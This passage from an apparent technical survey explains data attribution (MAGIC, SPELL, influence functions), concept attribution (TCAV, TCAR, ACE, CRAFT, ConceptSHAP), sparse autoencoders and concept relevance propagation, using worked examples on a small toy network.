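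MAGIC still extrapolates in a straight line, and its scores fall when more of the data is missing. In the toy network, even an exact derivative is almost zero once training has fitted A, so MAGIC would miss the drop from 3 to 1. The method also requires the trained model to respond smoothly to small changes in the data weights, which standard training often doesn't guarantee. Training for a few hundred steps first can fix this, but examples get no credit for their contribution during those steps.

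Part of MAGIC's advantage comes from a different definition of the target. Training the same network twice with different random starting weights, or with the data in a different order, can produce different outputs. If f is the output after retraining and f̂ a method's prediction, the expected squared error is

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

The variance comes from the randomness of training, and no attribution to data can remove it. Datamodels and TRAK therefore estimate how a newly trained model would behave on average. In MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix all the random choices and predict how a particular model would have behaved if trained on other data. This test puts TRAK at a disadvantage because TRAK was designed to estimate averages. Still, MAGIC's score of 0.96 means that the effects of data on a single model are predictable, which answers much of the objection that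 they depend too heavily on the training run. Averaging MAGIC's results over several runs gives the average effect.

The methods also differ greatly in cost:

| Method | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One retraining per training example |
| Data Shapley | 2ⁿ trainings if exact |
| Datamodels | 300,000 trainings for CIFAR-10, shared by all predictions |
| TracIn | Gradients for every example at each saved checkpoint |
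| TRAK | Gradients for every example from each of a few networks |
| MAGIC | Three to five times the cost of training, for each prediction |

For a single CIFAR-10 prediction, MAGIC takes about 15 minutes on one processor, and TRAK is 20 to 100 times slower. But TRAK's running time hardly grows with the number of predictions, so it becomes faster than MAGIC when there are many.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation MAGIC needs for large numbers of predictions. One backward pass through training can measure a weighted combination of several predictions instead of a single prediction. The paper's algorithm, SPELL, chooses a limited number of combinations and uses them to estimate the credits for each prediction. The table gives the LDS for 500 predictions after removing 1% of the data, for CIFAR-10 and for a 92-million-parameter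 language model fine-tuned on simple stories.

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.335 | 0.393 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.454 | 0.545 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.909 | 0.995 |

SPELL beat every practical alternative with the same amount of compute, but with a fifth of the passes it still reaches only about half the score. A related algorithm, MAGE, recovers the sizes of the credits more accurately but has a lower LDS, because errors on predictions with large credits dominate its measure of accuracy. The exact credits for a prediction averaged nearly zero, much as the theory of influence functions implies.

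### Similar examples and influential ones

Attribution results often appear as a row of training images that resemble the test image. Such a row is persuasive, even though a search for similar images could produce it without using anything the network learned. Park and colleagues consider manual inspection useful as a first check but often subjective and unreliable.

Similarity and influence overlap. The largest positive coefficients in datamodels tend to belong to similar images of the same class. But Koh and Liang found clear exceptions when they compared two classifiers that distinguish dogs from fish. For a simple classifier working on raw pixels, the most influential images were close to the test image in pixel values, and nearby fish mostly helped it recognise a fish. For an Inception network with only its last layer retrained, some of the most helpful training images were dogs that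 looked nothing like the test fish. A dog image can help the network learn which features do not indicate a fish.

The Hessian strongly affects influence estimates. Koh and Liang trained a linear classifier to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 and calculated influence with and without H⁻¹. Without it, every 7 in the training data appeared to help the model classify a test image of a 7. This was inevitable because pixel values are never negative, so the gradients of any two 7s point in broadly the same direction. Many of the 7s were actually harmful. TracIn also omits the Hessian, but it compares gradients at several stages of training.

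*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) reports that gradient-based methods give too much influence to outliers with very large gradients. Pruthi and colleagues noticed that misclassified training examples strongly affected many unrelated predictions, so they removed these examples from their lists to see a clearer pattern. Another solution is to scale every gradient to the same length, but this can raise the scores of very short texts.

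### Language models in 2026

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes LoRIF, a gradient-based attribution method that scales to models with 70 billion parameters by storing a compressed form of each example's gradient. The exact derivatives behind MAGIC are harder to scale, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computed them for models of up to 2 billion parameters. Retraining the largest models hundreds of times to measure an LDS takes too much compute, so researchers often test methods on practical tasks such as selecting good training data or finding the source of a fact. Park and colleagues warn that these results may depend too much on the task.

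In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on small language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full data and another without any of the sentences they could find with a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun or the two names in a fact. They looked only at cases that the full model got right and the other got wrong, so the removed sentences must have mattered. To isolate the property, they ranked training sentences by their influence on a correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself".

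The share of the top ten results that had the property reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns and at most 35% for facts. BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time, but did worse than the best influence method on most of the other tasks, including facts. K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, was the most consistent of the three influence methods, and the one that ignored the Hessian was the weakest.

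A low share doesn't prove that the attributions were wrong. A model may learn to complete "The boy hurt himself" partly from sentences like "The boy hurt his knee", which contain no reflexive pronoun. Many of the other results were partial evidence of this kind. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study in which removing such indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. For facts, 66% of the top results mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. Some of these may have made the right answer more familiar without stating the fact. Others were fragments such as a city and a date, which the researchers blame on scaling all gradients to the same length. The researchers did not retrain the models without the retrieved sentences, so they can't separate real influence from error in these cases.

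Newer methods score different units or compare examples differently. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant texts and distractors make attribution less accurate, and improves accuracy by scoring single tokens and combining the highest scores in each document. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) starts from a text the model wrote, trains one copy of the model slightly towards that text and another slightly away from it, and ranks training examples by how much their loss differs between the two copies. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses interpretability methods to trace broader behaviours to training data.

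*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone in a dispute over data could choose, from the many available methods, the one that supports their claim. It also cautions that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture of influence. Anyone who uses such scores to pay for data or assign blame should therefore choose the methods before seeing the results.

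## Concept level: credit to properties a person can name

Concept-level attribution gives credit to a property such as "striped". A pixel map can highlight a zebra's flank, and data attribution can list the training photographs that influenced a prediction, but a person still has to work out that the stripes mattered. A concept-level method first has to find the property in the network's activations, and the credits depend heavily on how it does so.

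### What counts as a concept

A concept is a property that recurs across inputs and that a person can recognise. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) requires examples of a concept to be meaningful on their own, similar to each other and different from examples of other concepts. It also requires the concept to be important for the prediction. Importance is better treated as a result of attribution than as part of the definition, because otherwise an attribution could never give zero credit to a concept, such as "grass", that the network ignores.

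Kůr and colleagues distinguish the concept, which is a function of the input, from the extractor, which estimates it from a layer's activations. A single neuron can serve as an extractor, but usually a poor one. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, looked for the best description of each of 512 neurons in a network that recognises scenes. A description could combine up to three concepts, as in "(cat and white) or dog". They measured the overlap between the image regions where the neuron was active and those that fitted the description, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. With human labels for the concepts, the average overlap was 0.22 for the neurons' weakest activations and 0.07 for their strongest. Part of the mismatch may come from enlarging coarse activation maps to the size of the image, but most of these neurons still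 don't correspond to one nameable property.

### TCAV

The best-known concept method lets the user choose the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call it Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", it takes six steps:

1. The user collects photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs for contrast. In some experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.
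2. The network processes both sets, and TCAV records the activations h in a chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations with a flat boundary. The direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector v, scaled to length 1.
4. For each zebra photograph x, TCAV calculates the directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activations move along v. If g is the part of the network after the chosen layer, this is S(x) = ∇g(h) · v.
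5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.
6. TCAV repeats the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and uses a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5.

The user can test a concept without retraining the network, even if the concept was never a label in the training data. Kim and colleagues examined two widely used image classifiers and confirmed some expected links, such as red with fire engines and huskies with dogsleds.

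In the toy network, g computes f = 2·h1 + h2, so its gradient in hidden space is (2, 1) for every input. For a concept in the direction (1, 1)/√2, the derivative is (2 + 1)/√2 = 3/√2, or about 2.12, for every image. Since it is always positive, the TCAV score is 1. If the output weights were 0.002 and 0.001 instead of 2 and 1, the concept would hardly affect the output, but its score would still be 1.

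The score therefore measures how consistently a concept pushes the output upwards, not how much it contributes. Kim and colleagues note that a measure could also include the size of the derivative. To give a share of the output, the derivative would still have to be multiplied by the amount of the concept in the image. The toy image (1, 1, 1, 0) has hidden values (1, 1), which is √2 times the concept direction. The derivative along that direction is 3/√2, so the concept's credit is √2 · 3/√2 = 3.

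Because the score counts signs, a small change in the concept direction can also make it jump. The direction (1, −2) is at right angles to the gradient, so the derivative along it is zero. Turning it slightly to (1, −1.9) gives a TCAV score of 1, and turning it slightly the other way to (1, −2.1) gives a score of 0. The repeated runs can reveal this problem, because the scores will vary widely if small changes in the examples move v from one side of such a direction to the other.

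### Whether the examples capture the concept

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random, so Kim and colleagues added the significance test. It checks that the vector has a consistent relationship with the class, but it can't confirm that the vector represents the concept the user had in mind.

Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures labelled "CEO" and used it to sort photographs of stripes. The three closest matches were all pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. A high score for this vector might therefore mean that the network uses business clothing, in which case the label "CEO" would be misleading.

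The contrasting pictures matter as much as the examples. Suppose the only example of a concept is the toy image (1, 1, 1, 0), with hidden values (1, 1). The boundary that leaves the widest margin on both sides then depends on the contrasting image:

| Contrasting image | Its hidden values | Concept vector | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1)/√2 | 2.12 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 |
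| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |

Each row uses the same concept example, but the vector represents whatever distinguishes that example from the contrasting image. Kim and colleagues use this in relative TCAV, which contrasts one concept with related ones, such as stripes with dots and meshes. A user who wants to know whether stripes matter more than other textures gets a more precise answer from this contrast than from one with random photographs.

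### Concepts that do not lie along one direction

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate the activations of examples that show a concept from those of examples that don't. Crabbé and van der Schaar, in *Concept Activation Regions*, point out that training doesn't push a network to arrange its activations this way, because it doesn't use the concept labels. Their example is a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose its last hidden layer places tigers near (1, 1), zebras near (−1, −1), lions near (1, −1) and cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the other three, but no straight line can separate the two striped animals from the two plain ones.

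Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region of activation space. Let κ(h, h′) measure how close two sets of activations are. The concept density at h is

ρ(h) = average κ to the concept examples − average κ to the contrasting examples

and the concept is present where the density is positive. To save computation, a classifier with a curved boundary learns the region from the two sets. The resulting score, TCAR, is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region.

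On three datasets, the curved classifiers recognised concepts in new examples substantially better than linear ones did, especially in the deeper layers. TCAR scores also matched how often each concept occurs in each class more closely than TCAV scores did. The correlations for TCAR were 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. For example, TCAV wrongly linked American crows with yellow wings.

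The accuracy results are good evidence against assuming that concepts are linear. The correlations are weaker evidence, because TCAR measures whether a concept is present, while TCAV measures how sensitive the output is to it. If every zebra in a dataset stands on grass, "grass" gets a TCAR score near 1 even if the network ignores it. A method that measures what the network uses need not match how often a concept occurs. TCAR is better for finding a concept in the activations than for crediting it with the output.

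The same distinction applies to a network that Crabbé and van der Schaar trained to predict deaths from prostate cancer, using data on 171,942 men. Doctors grade these tumours from 1 to 5. The grade was not an input, but classifiers could read it from the last hidden layer with 90% to 100% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the network had rediscovered the grading system. However, doctors calculate the grade from two scores that were among the inputs, so the layer might preserve enough information to recover the grade even if the network does not use it as a concept.

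Another option is to build the concepts into the network. Kůr and colleagues describe concept bottleneck models, which first estimate a list of concepts and then calculate the prediction from these estimates alone. The units of attribution are part of the model, so nobody has to find them afterwards. But the developer must choose the concepts before training, which Crabbé and van der Schaar consider unsuitable for tasks where nobody yet knows which concepts matter.

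### ACE and CRAFT

TCAV users can test only the concepts they think of. Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE) instead searches for concepts. It divides each photograph into segments at three levels of detail, resizes the segments and runs each one through the network. It then groups segments with similar activations into clusters, removes outliers and treats each cluster as a concept, which TCAV scores. Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes, using 50 photographs of each.

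For "police van", the lettering on the vehicle was important but the asphalt was not. For "basketball", the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball. The researchers checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48 of them, which may explain why the network relied on jerseys.

The clusters also met the definition of a concept reasonably well. When 30 people described each one in a single word, an average of 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. In a test on 1,000 photographs, removing the five highest-scoring concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly.

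ACE has to put each segment in exactly one cluster. A patch of striped fur can therefore count as "stripes" or as "fur", but not as both. CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues, in *CRAFT*, developed to address this and other weaknesses, lets concepts add up. It takes the images that the network assigns to a class, including the wrong ones, because the aim is to explain the network and not the labels. It cuts crops from them and records each crop's activations in a table A, with one row per crop and one column per channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then finds two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers and minimise

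‖A − UWᵀ‖²

The columns of W are the concept directions, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. Because no values are negative, concepts can only add to a crop's activations, which tends to produce recognisable parts. For "chain saw", the concepts appeared to include the engine, the blade, a human head and vegetation. For a new image, CRAFT keeps W fixed and looks for the non-negative amounts of each concept that best reproduce the image's activations.

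When a concept remains hard to interpret, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which it is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, which can split the concept into several clearer ones. CRAFT uses an earlier layer because late layers tend to produce similar activations for all images of a class, an effect called neural collapse.

To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1 and records how the output varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of the output's variance that remains, on average, when all the other concepts are fixed, and it includes the concept's interactions with them. Removing concepts in order of importance lowered the output faster with this ranking than with TCAV's.

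Sobol indices measure how much each concept contributes to the variance of the output, not to the output itself. If the two concepts in the toy network are h1 and h2, and both equal 1, the output under random multipliers is 2·m1 + m2. The variances of the two terms are 4/12 and 1/12, so the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. The contributions to the output are 2 and 1, but the indices have a ratio of 4 to 1 because variance grows with the square of the contribution. The indices also have no sign, so they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

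In one of CRAFT's examples, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed which areas mattered but did not explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts CRAFT identified were dirt and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

### Concept extraction as dictionary learning

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that ACE, CRAFT and principal component analysis (PCA) solve the same problem under different constraints. Each method finds a dictionary, a small set of directions from which the activations can be approximately rebuilt. The table gives results for the last layer of a ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes.

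| Method | Constraint | Reconstruction error | Share of zero coefficients | Change between data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering (ACE) | One concept per input | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| PCA | Directions at right angles | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Non-negative factorisation (CRAFT) | No negative numbers | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

PCA reconstructs the activations best but finds rather different concepts in different subsets of the data. It can also miss a concept that is present in every image, such as a dog's head in photographs of dogs, because it finds directions in which the data vary. Clustering is the most stable, but it assigns each activation to only one concept. Fel, Boutin and colleagues prefer non-negative factorisation as a compromise.

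Given a dictionary of concepts, assigning credit to them is an ordinary attribution problem. The inputs are the concept amounts u instead of pixels, and the function to explain is g(uVᵀ), where V holds the concept directions. The gradient with respect to u gives TCAV's directional derivative, and integrated gradients and occlusion work as usual. Researchers have proved that if the dictionary describes the last hidden layer, from which the network calculates its scores linearly, then gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all rank the concepts optimally for deletion and insertion tests. The proof takes the dictionary as given, so it doesn't help to choose between dictionaries.

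This also makes it possible to explain single images. For the class "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. The network mistook both an orange and a cathedral roof for lemons, the orange because of its peel and the roof because of its wedge shape.

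### How the dictionary changes the credit

The toy image (1, 1, 1, 0) has hidden values (1, 1). The dictionary {(1, 0), (0, 1)} represents these values as one unit of each concept, which gives credits of 2 and 1. The dictionary {(1, 1), (1, 0)} represents them as one unit of the first concept and none of the second, which gives credits of 3 and 0. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, and both sets of credits add up to the output of 3.

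The extraction methods can themselves lead to either answer. Suppose they see only two images, with hidden values (1, 1) and (1, 0), and look for two concepts:

| Method | First direction | Second direction | Credits for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 and 0 |
| PCA, without centring the data | (0.85, 0.53) | (0.53, −0.85) | 3.07 and −0.07 |
| Non-negative factorisation, one solution | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 and 1 |
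| Non-negative factorisation, another solution | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 and 0 |

Non-negative factorisation has more than one perfect solution here, and Fel, Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the factorisation is generally not unique. Of the two dictionaries, only {(1, 0), (0, 1)} could rebuild a third image with hidden values (0, 1), since the other would have to subtract (1, 0) from (1, 1). The ambiguity arises because the second hidden unit is never active without the first. Such ambiguity is probably common in practice, as ACE and CRAFT both use images of a single class, in which parts such as a dog's head and body usually appear together.

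Both sets of credits are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things, because a concept for "both patterns at once" is a different unit from a concept for either pattern. Anyone reporting a concept attribution should therefore specify the dictionary used, just as they should specify the baseline for a pixel attribution.

### Whether the concepts are sufficient

A list of important concepts can still leave out something essential. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, test for this by trying to recover the correct labels from the concepts alone. They train a small network that converts the concept scores back into activations, feed these into the rest of the original network and measure the accuracy. For a set S of concepts, the completeness score is

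η(S) = (accuracy from S − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the full network − accuracy of guessing)

Yeh and colleagues also call this property sufficiency, which is the clearer name because "completeness" can also mean a different property, that credits add up.

They define a concept's credit, ConceptSHAP, as its Shapley value with η as the payoff. Suppose a network gives a positive answer when exactly one of two concepts, a and b, is present, and each is present in half of the images, independently of the other. Knowing whether one concept is present doesn't help predict the answer, so η is 0 for either concept alone and 1 for both together. ConceptSHAP therefore gives each concept a credit of ½. If the network calculates its answer as a + b − 2ab, the derivative with respect to a is positive in half of the positive images and negative in the other half, so the TCAV score is 0.5, the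 same as for a meaningless direction.

ConceptSHAP divides accuracy over a dataset, so it gives global credit. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) argues that this neglects the structure of individual images, and uses Shapley values to explain one image at a time. Because ConceptSHAP's payoff is accuracy, a concept can also get more credit than another that has a larger effect on the classifier's score. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts in a classifier of film reviews, with a completeness of 0.97. One consisted of direct criticism, with words such as "awful" and "waste", and another of milder negative phrases. Adding examples of the first to reviews lowered the average score from 0.516 to 0.103, while adding examples of the second lowered it only to 0.364. The second still got slightly more credit, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suspect that it helps the classifier recognise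 mildly negative reviews.

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a simple formula for the accuracy term in η for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction. The formula gives the accuracy of guessing the network's more common answer for inputs with the concept and its more common answer for inputs without it. If a network answers "cow" for 90% of images with grass and 20% of those without, and half of the images contain grass, this guess is right 85% of the time. Sufficiency can't distinguish a network that responds to grass from one that responds only to cows that happen to stand on it.

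Nor can it choose between the two toy dictionaries, since both preserve all the information in the hidden layer. It can only detect missing information. Kůr and colleagues prove how this is related to reconstruction:

sufficiency error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The sufficiency error is the smallest error that any formula could achieve when predicting the network's output from the concepts. The fidelity error is the difference between the network's output for the original activations and its output for the rebuilt ones. L is the maximum rate at which the output can change as the activations change.

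Suppose the toy dictionary contains only (1, 1)/√2, and the two images have hidden values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both are rebuilt as (½, ½), which gives an output of 1.5 for each image instead of 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the fidelity error is ½. No other formula based on the concept's value could do better for both images, because that value is the same in each. The reconstruction error is about 0.71 and L is √5, so the upper bound on the fidelity error is about 1.58, more than three times the actual error.

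*Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (Herdt and Otero Baguer, 2025) used collages to test whether a class's concepts are sufficient for a real network to predict that class. Herdt and Otero Baguer extracted six concepts per class, found the image crop that best matched each concept and combined the six crops into one picture. To make the test harder, they took crops only from photographs that the network had assigned to other classes. The network labelled one collage "basketball" even though its crops came from pictures labelled "balloon", "racket", "volleyball", "rugby ball" and "wooden spoon".

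This worked for 71% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with concepts from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, and for 30% with concepts from an earlier layer. These results show that the extracted concepts are often enough to produce a class, at least in the late layer, but they don't show that the network needs them. Some failures involve similar classes. In another version of the test, which used the earlier layer and allowed crops from any photograph, the network scored the collage for "Alaskan malamute" higher as an Eskimo dog.

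### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who study language models usually learn much larger dictionaries. They start from the superposition hypothesis that a network represents more properties than a layer has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Only a few properties are active at a time, so the overlaps cause little interference. This would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things.

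A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. In its basic form, it calculates a list of non-negative coefficients u from the activations h and rebuilds h as a weighted sum of directions dⱼ:

u = ReLU(Wh + b), ĥ = Σⱼ uⱼdⱼ + c

where b and c are constants. Training adjusts the directions and all the other parameters to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ uⱼ

The second term penalises large coefficients, so most of them become zero. Other versions limit the number of active coefficients directly. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many directions as there are dimensions. Each direction is called a feature, and it counts as a concept only if people can recognise what activates it. As with any other dictionary, one can give credit to a feature by multiplying its coefficient by the derivative of the output along its direction.

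The penalty affects the choice of dictionary. In the toy network, with directions of length 1, the dictionary {(1, 0), (0, 1)} needs coefficients that total 2 to rebuild (1, 1), while a dictionary that contains (1, 1)/√2 needs only √2 (about 1.41). Training a sparse autoencoder therefore favors the merged direction, which gets all 3 points of credit even though the network uses two hidden units with different weights. Even among dictionaries of three directions that can exactly rebuild every combination, the one with the lowest penalty contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and the merged direction, and the merged direction still gets all the credit. The penalty favors brief descriptions of the activations, and these need not match the steps of the network's calculation.

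*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) notes that early work with sparse autoencoders on small language models found recognisable features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and that researchers later applied the method to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. But it also lists 2025 studies in which sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks, generalised badly or gave results that depended on their random starting values.

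The paper's first experiment used artificial activations with known features. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each example was the sum of about 20 of them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real language models, all four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, almost all of them very common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9%, while another type found 3 of the 3,200. So an autoencoder can recover the true features under favourable conditions, but good reconstruction doesn't show that it has done so.

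The researchers then trained autoencoders on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with versions that were partly random. One version kept its random directions throughout training, another kept its random encoder weights W, and a third could move each direction only slightly from its random starting point. The scores for Gemma-2-2B were close:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
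|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute of a fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability score, a language model describes each feature and then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active. A partly random dictionary gets almost the same score, so a plausible description is weak evidence that a feature is one of the network's own units.

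The comparison is limited, though, because the third version let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so a turn of 37 degrees towards a target raises the cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.6, which leaves room for considerable learning. The versions with frozen directions also learned when to activate them. The results therefore give more reason to doubt the usual measures as proof of meaningful features than to conclude that trained autoencoders learn nothing.

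In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of autoencoder on activations from three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. On several measures, small amounts of data were almost enough. With 5 million tokens, the language model's predictions from rebuilt activations were only modestly worse than with 500 million, and single features detected known concepts about as well.

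The features themselves were much less consistent. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched features from the full training run. With 50 million tokens, the figure was 29%. An autoencoder can thus perform about as well with a largely different dictionary, as one would expect from the toy example. Choosing unusually diverse activations as training data often made features easier to describe but made the reconstruction worse.

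Ghosh and colleagues prove that an autoencoder trained on a random part of the data and one trained on all of it will converge on the same features as the amount of data grows, provided that four conditions hold. The autoencoders must have the same objective, the data must represent the same distribution, training must approach the best solution, and there must be only one best set of features. The last condition is the hardest to guarantee, because more data doesn't help when several sets of features fit equally well.

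Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier studies of this instability. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different features. But Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by these features were similar, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they formed groups spanning reproducible spaces. The instability may therefore lie mainly in how a space is divided into directions, rather than in the space itself.

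The toy dictionaries {(1, 0), (0, 1)} and {(1, 1), (1, 0)}, for example, divide the 3 points of credit differently but span the same plane, which gets a total of 3 in both cases. So credit to a group of features may be more reliable than credit to each one, although a group is harder to name. A sensible check on a claim about a single feature is to train a second autoencoder from a different random start and see whether a matching feature gets similar credit.

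## Following credit across several levels

Pixel attribution shows where the evidence is in an image, and concept attribution shows which concept it represents. Some methods combine them by dividing the output among pairs of units, such as a pixel and a concept, so that each score applies to a specific concept at a specific location.

### A table of pixels and concepts

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, describe the calculation in two steps. The network first turns the pixels x into concept values h, and then turns these into the output y. If E(a, b) stands for any method that divides the credit for a among the units b, then

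R_k = E(y, h)

R_pk = E(R_k, x)

The first line computes the credit R_k of each concept k. The second line divides that credit among the pixels, as if it were the output being explained. R_pk is what pixel p contributes to the output through concept k.

In the toy network, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), h2 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and f = 2·h1 + h2, and the image (1, 1, 1, 0) scores 3. Let h1 and h2 be the concepts. With Shapley values and a black baseline, h1 gets 2 and h2 gets 1. Pixels x1 and x2 split the 2 equally because h1 needs both of them, and x3 gets the whole of the 1:

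| Pixel | Through h1 | Through h2 | Pixel total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept total | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The row sums are the ordinary pixel attribution, (1, 1, 1, 0), and the column sums are the concept attribution, (2, 1).

Reporting only one set of sums loses information. In the pixel totals, x1, x2 and x3 look alike, although x1 and x2 contribute only together and x3 contributes by itself. The concept totals contain no positions. Both sets together still do not determine the table, because all the totals would be the same if x1 and x3 worked through h1, and x2 through h2. A heatmap printed next to a list of concept scores therefore does not show which pixels belong to which concept.

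For a photograph that the image classifier VGG-16 labels "basketball", Chormai and colleagues split one heatmap into four, which appear to show the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Nobody had labelled these concepts, so the researchers had to find them among the activations. They write the credit of a direction u, scaled to length 1, as

R = (u · a)(u · c)

where a holds the activations and c measures how strongly the output responds to each of them. Principal component analysis can return directions that the output ignores. Their method, principal relevant component analysis, looks for directions with the highest average credit. A companion method searches for several groups of directions that capture different parts of the prediction.

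A direction can get high credit without matching any of the network's own units. In the toy network, a is (1, 1) and c is (2, 1). The direction with the highest credit for this image is about (0.81, 0.58), which lies between h1 and h2. It gets 3.08 points, leaving −0.08 for the rest. The columns of the table depend on the choice of concepts, just as ordinary concept credits do.

### When the entries add up

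The entries sum to the output if credit is conserved at both steps. The concept credits must sum to y, and the entries in each column must sum to that concept's credit:

Σ_k R_k = y and Σ_p R_pk = R_k, so Σ_pk R_pk = y

This assumes that the output is zero at the baseline. Separately, the table splits up the usual heatmap only if each row sums to the pixel's ordinary credit, Σ_k R_pk = R_p.

In the toy network, gradient times input meets the row condition but does not preserve the total. Its columns are (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). The rows sum to (2, 2, 1, 0), as they should for this method, but the entries add up to 5 because the bias inside h1 receives no credit. Chormai and colleagues show that gradient times input satisfies both conditions if the network is piecewise linear and doubling its input always doubles its output, which rules out most biases.

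With Shapley values and integrated gradients, an exact second step would require recalculating the concept credits for every altered version of the image. To avoid this, Chormai and colleagues fix the ratio of each concept's credit to its activation at its value for the original image. This preserves the total credit, but a pixel's credits summed across concepts generally no longer equal its ordinary credit.

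Suppose the score is the smaller of h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x3, and all three pixels equal 1. The concepts h1 and h2 each get ½. Dividing each concept's credit among its pixels in fixed ratios gives the pixels ¼, ¼ and ½, but their ordinary Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Both sets sum to 1, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the difference.

### Concept relevance propagation

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) fills in the table one column at a time. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, add a mask mⱼ to layer-wise relevance propagation:

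relevance from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · mⱼ · rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j, zⱼ is the sum of these contributions and rⱼ is the relevance of j. The mask is 1 if unit j belongs to the chosen concept and 0 if it doesn't. Layers without a chosen concept let everything through. Choosing h1 in the toy network blocks the relevance of h2, and the αβ-rule with α = 1 and β = 0 then gives the pixels (1, 1, 0, 0), the first column of the table.

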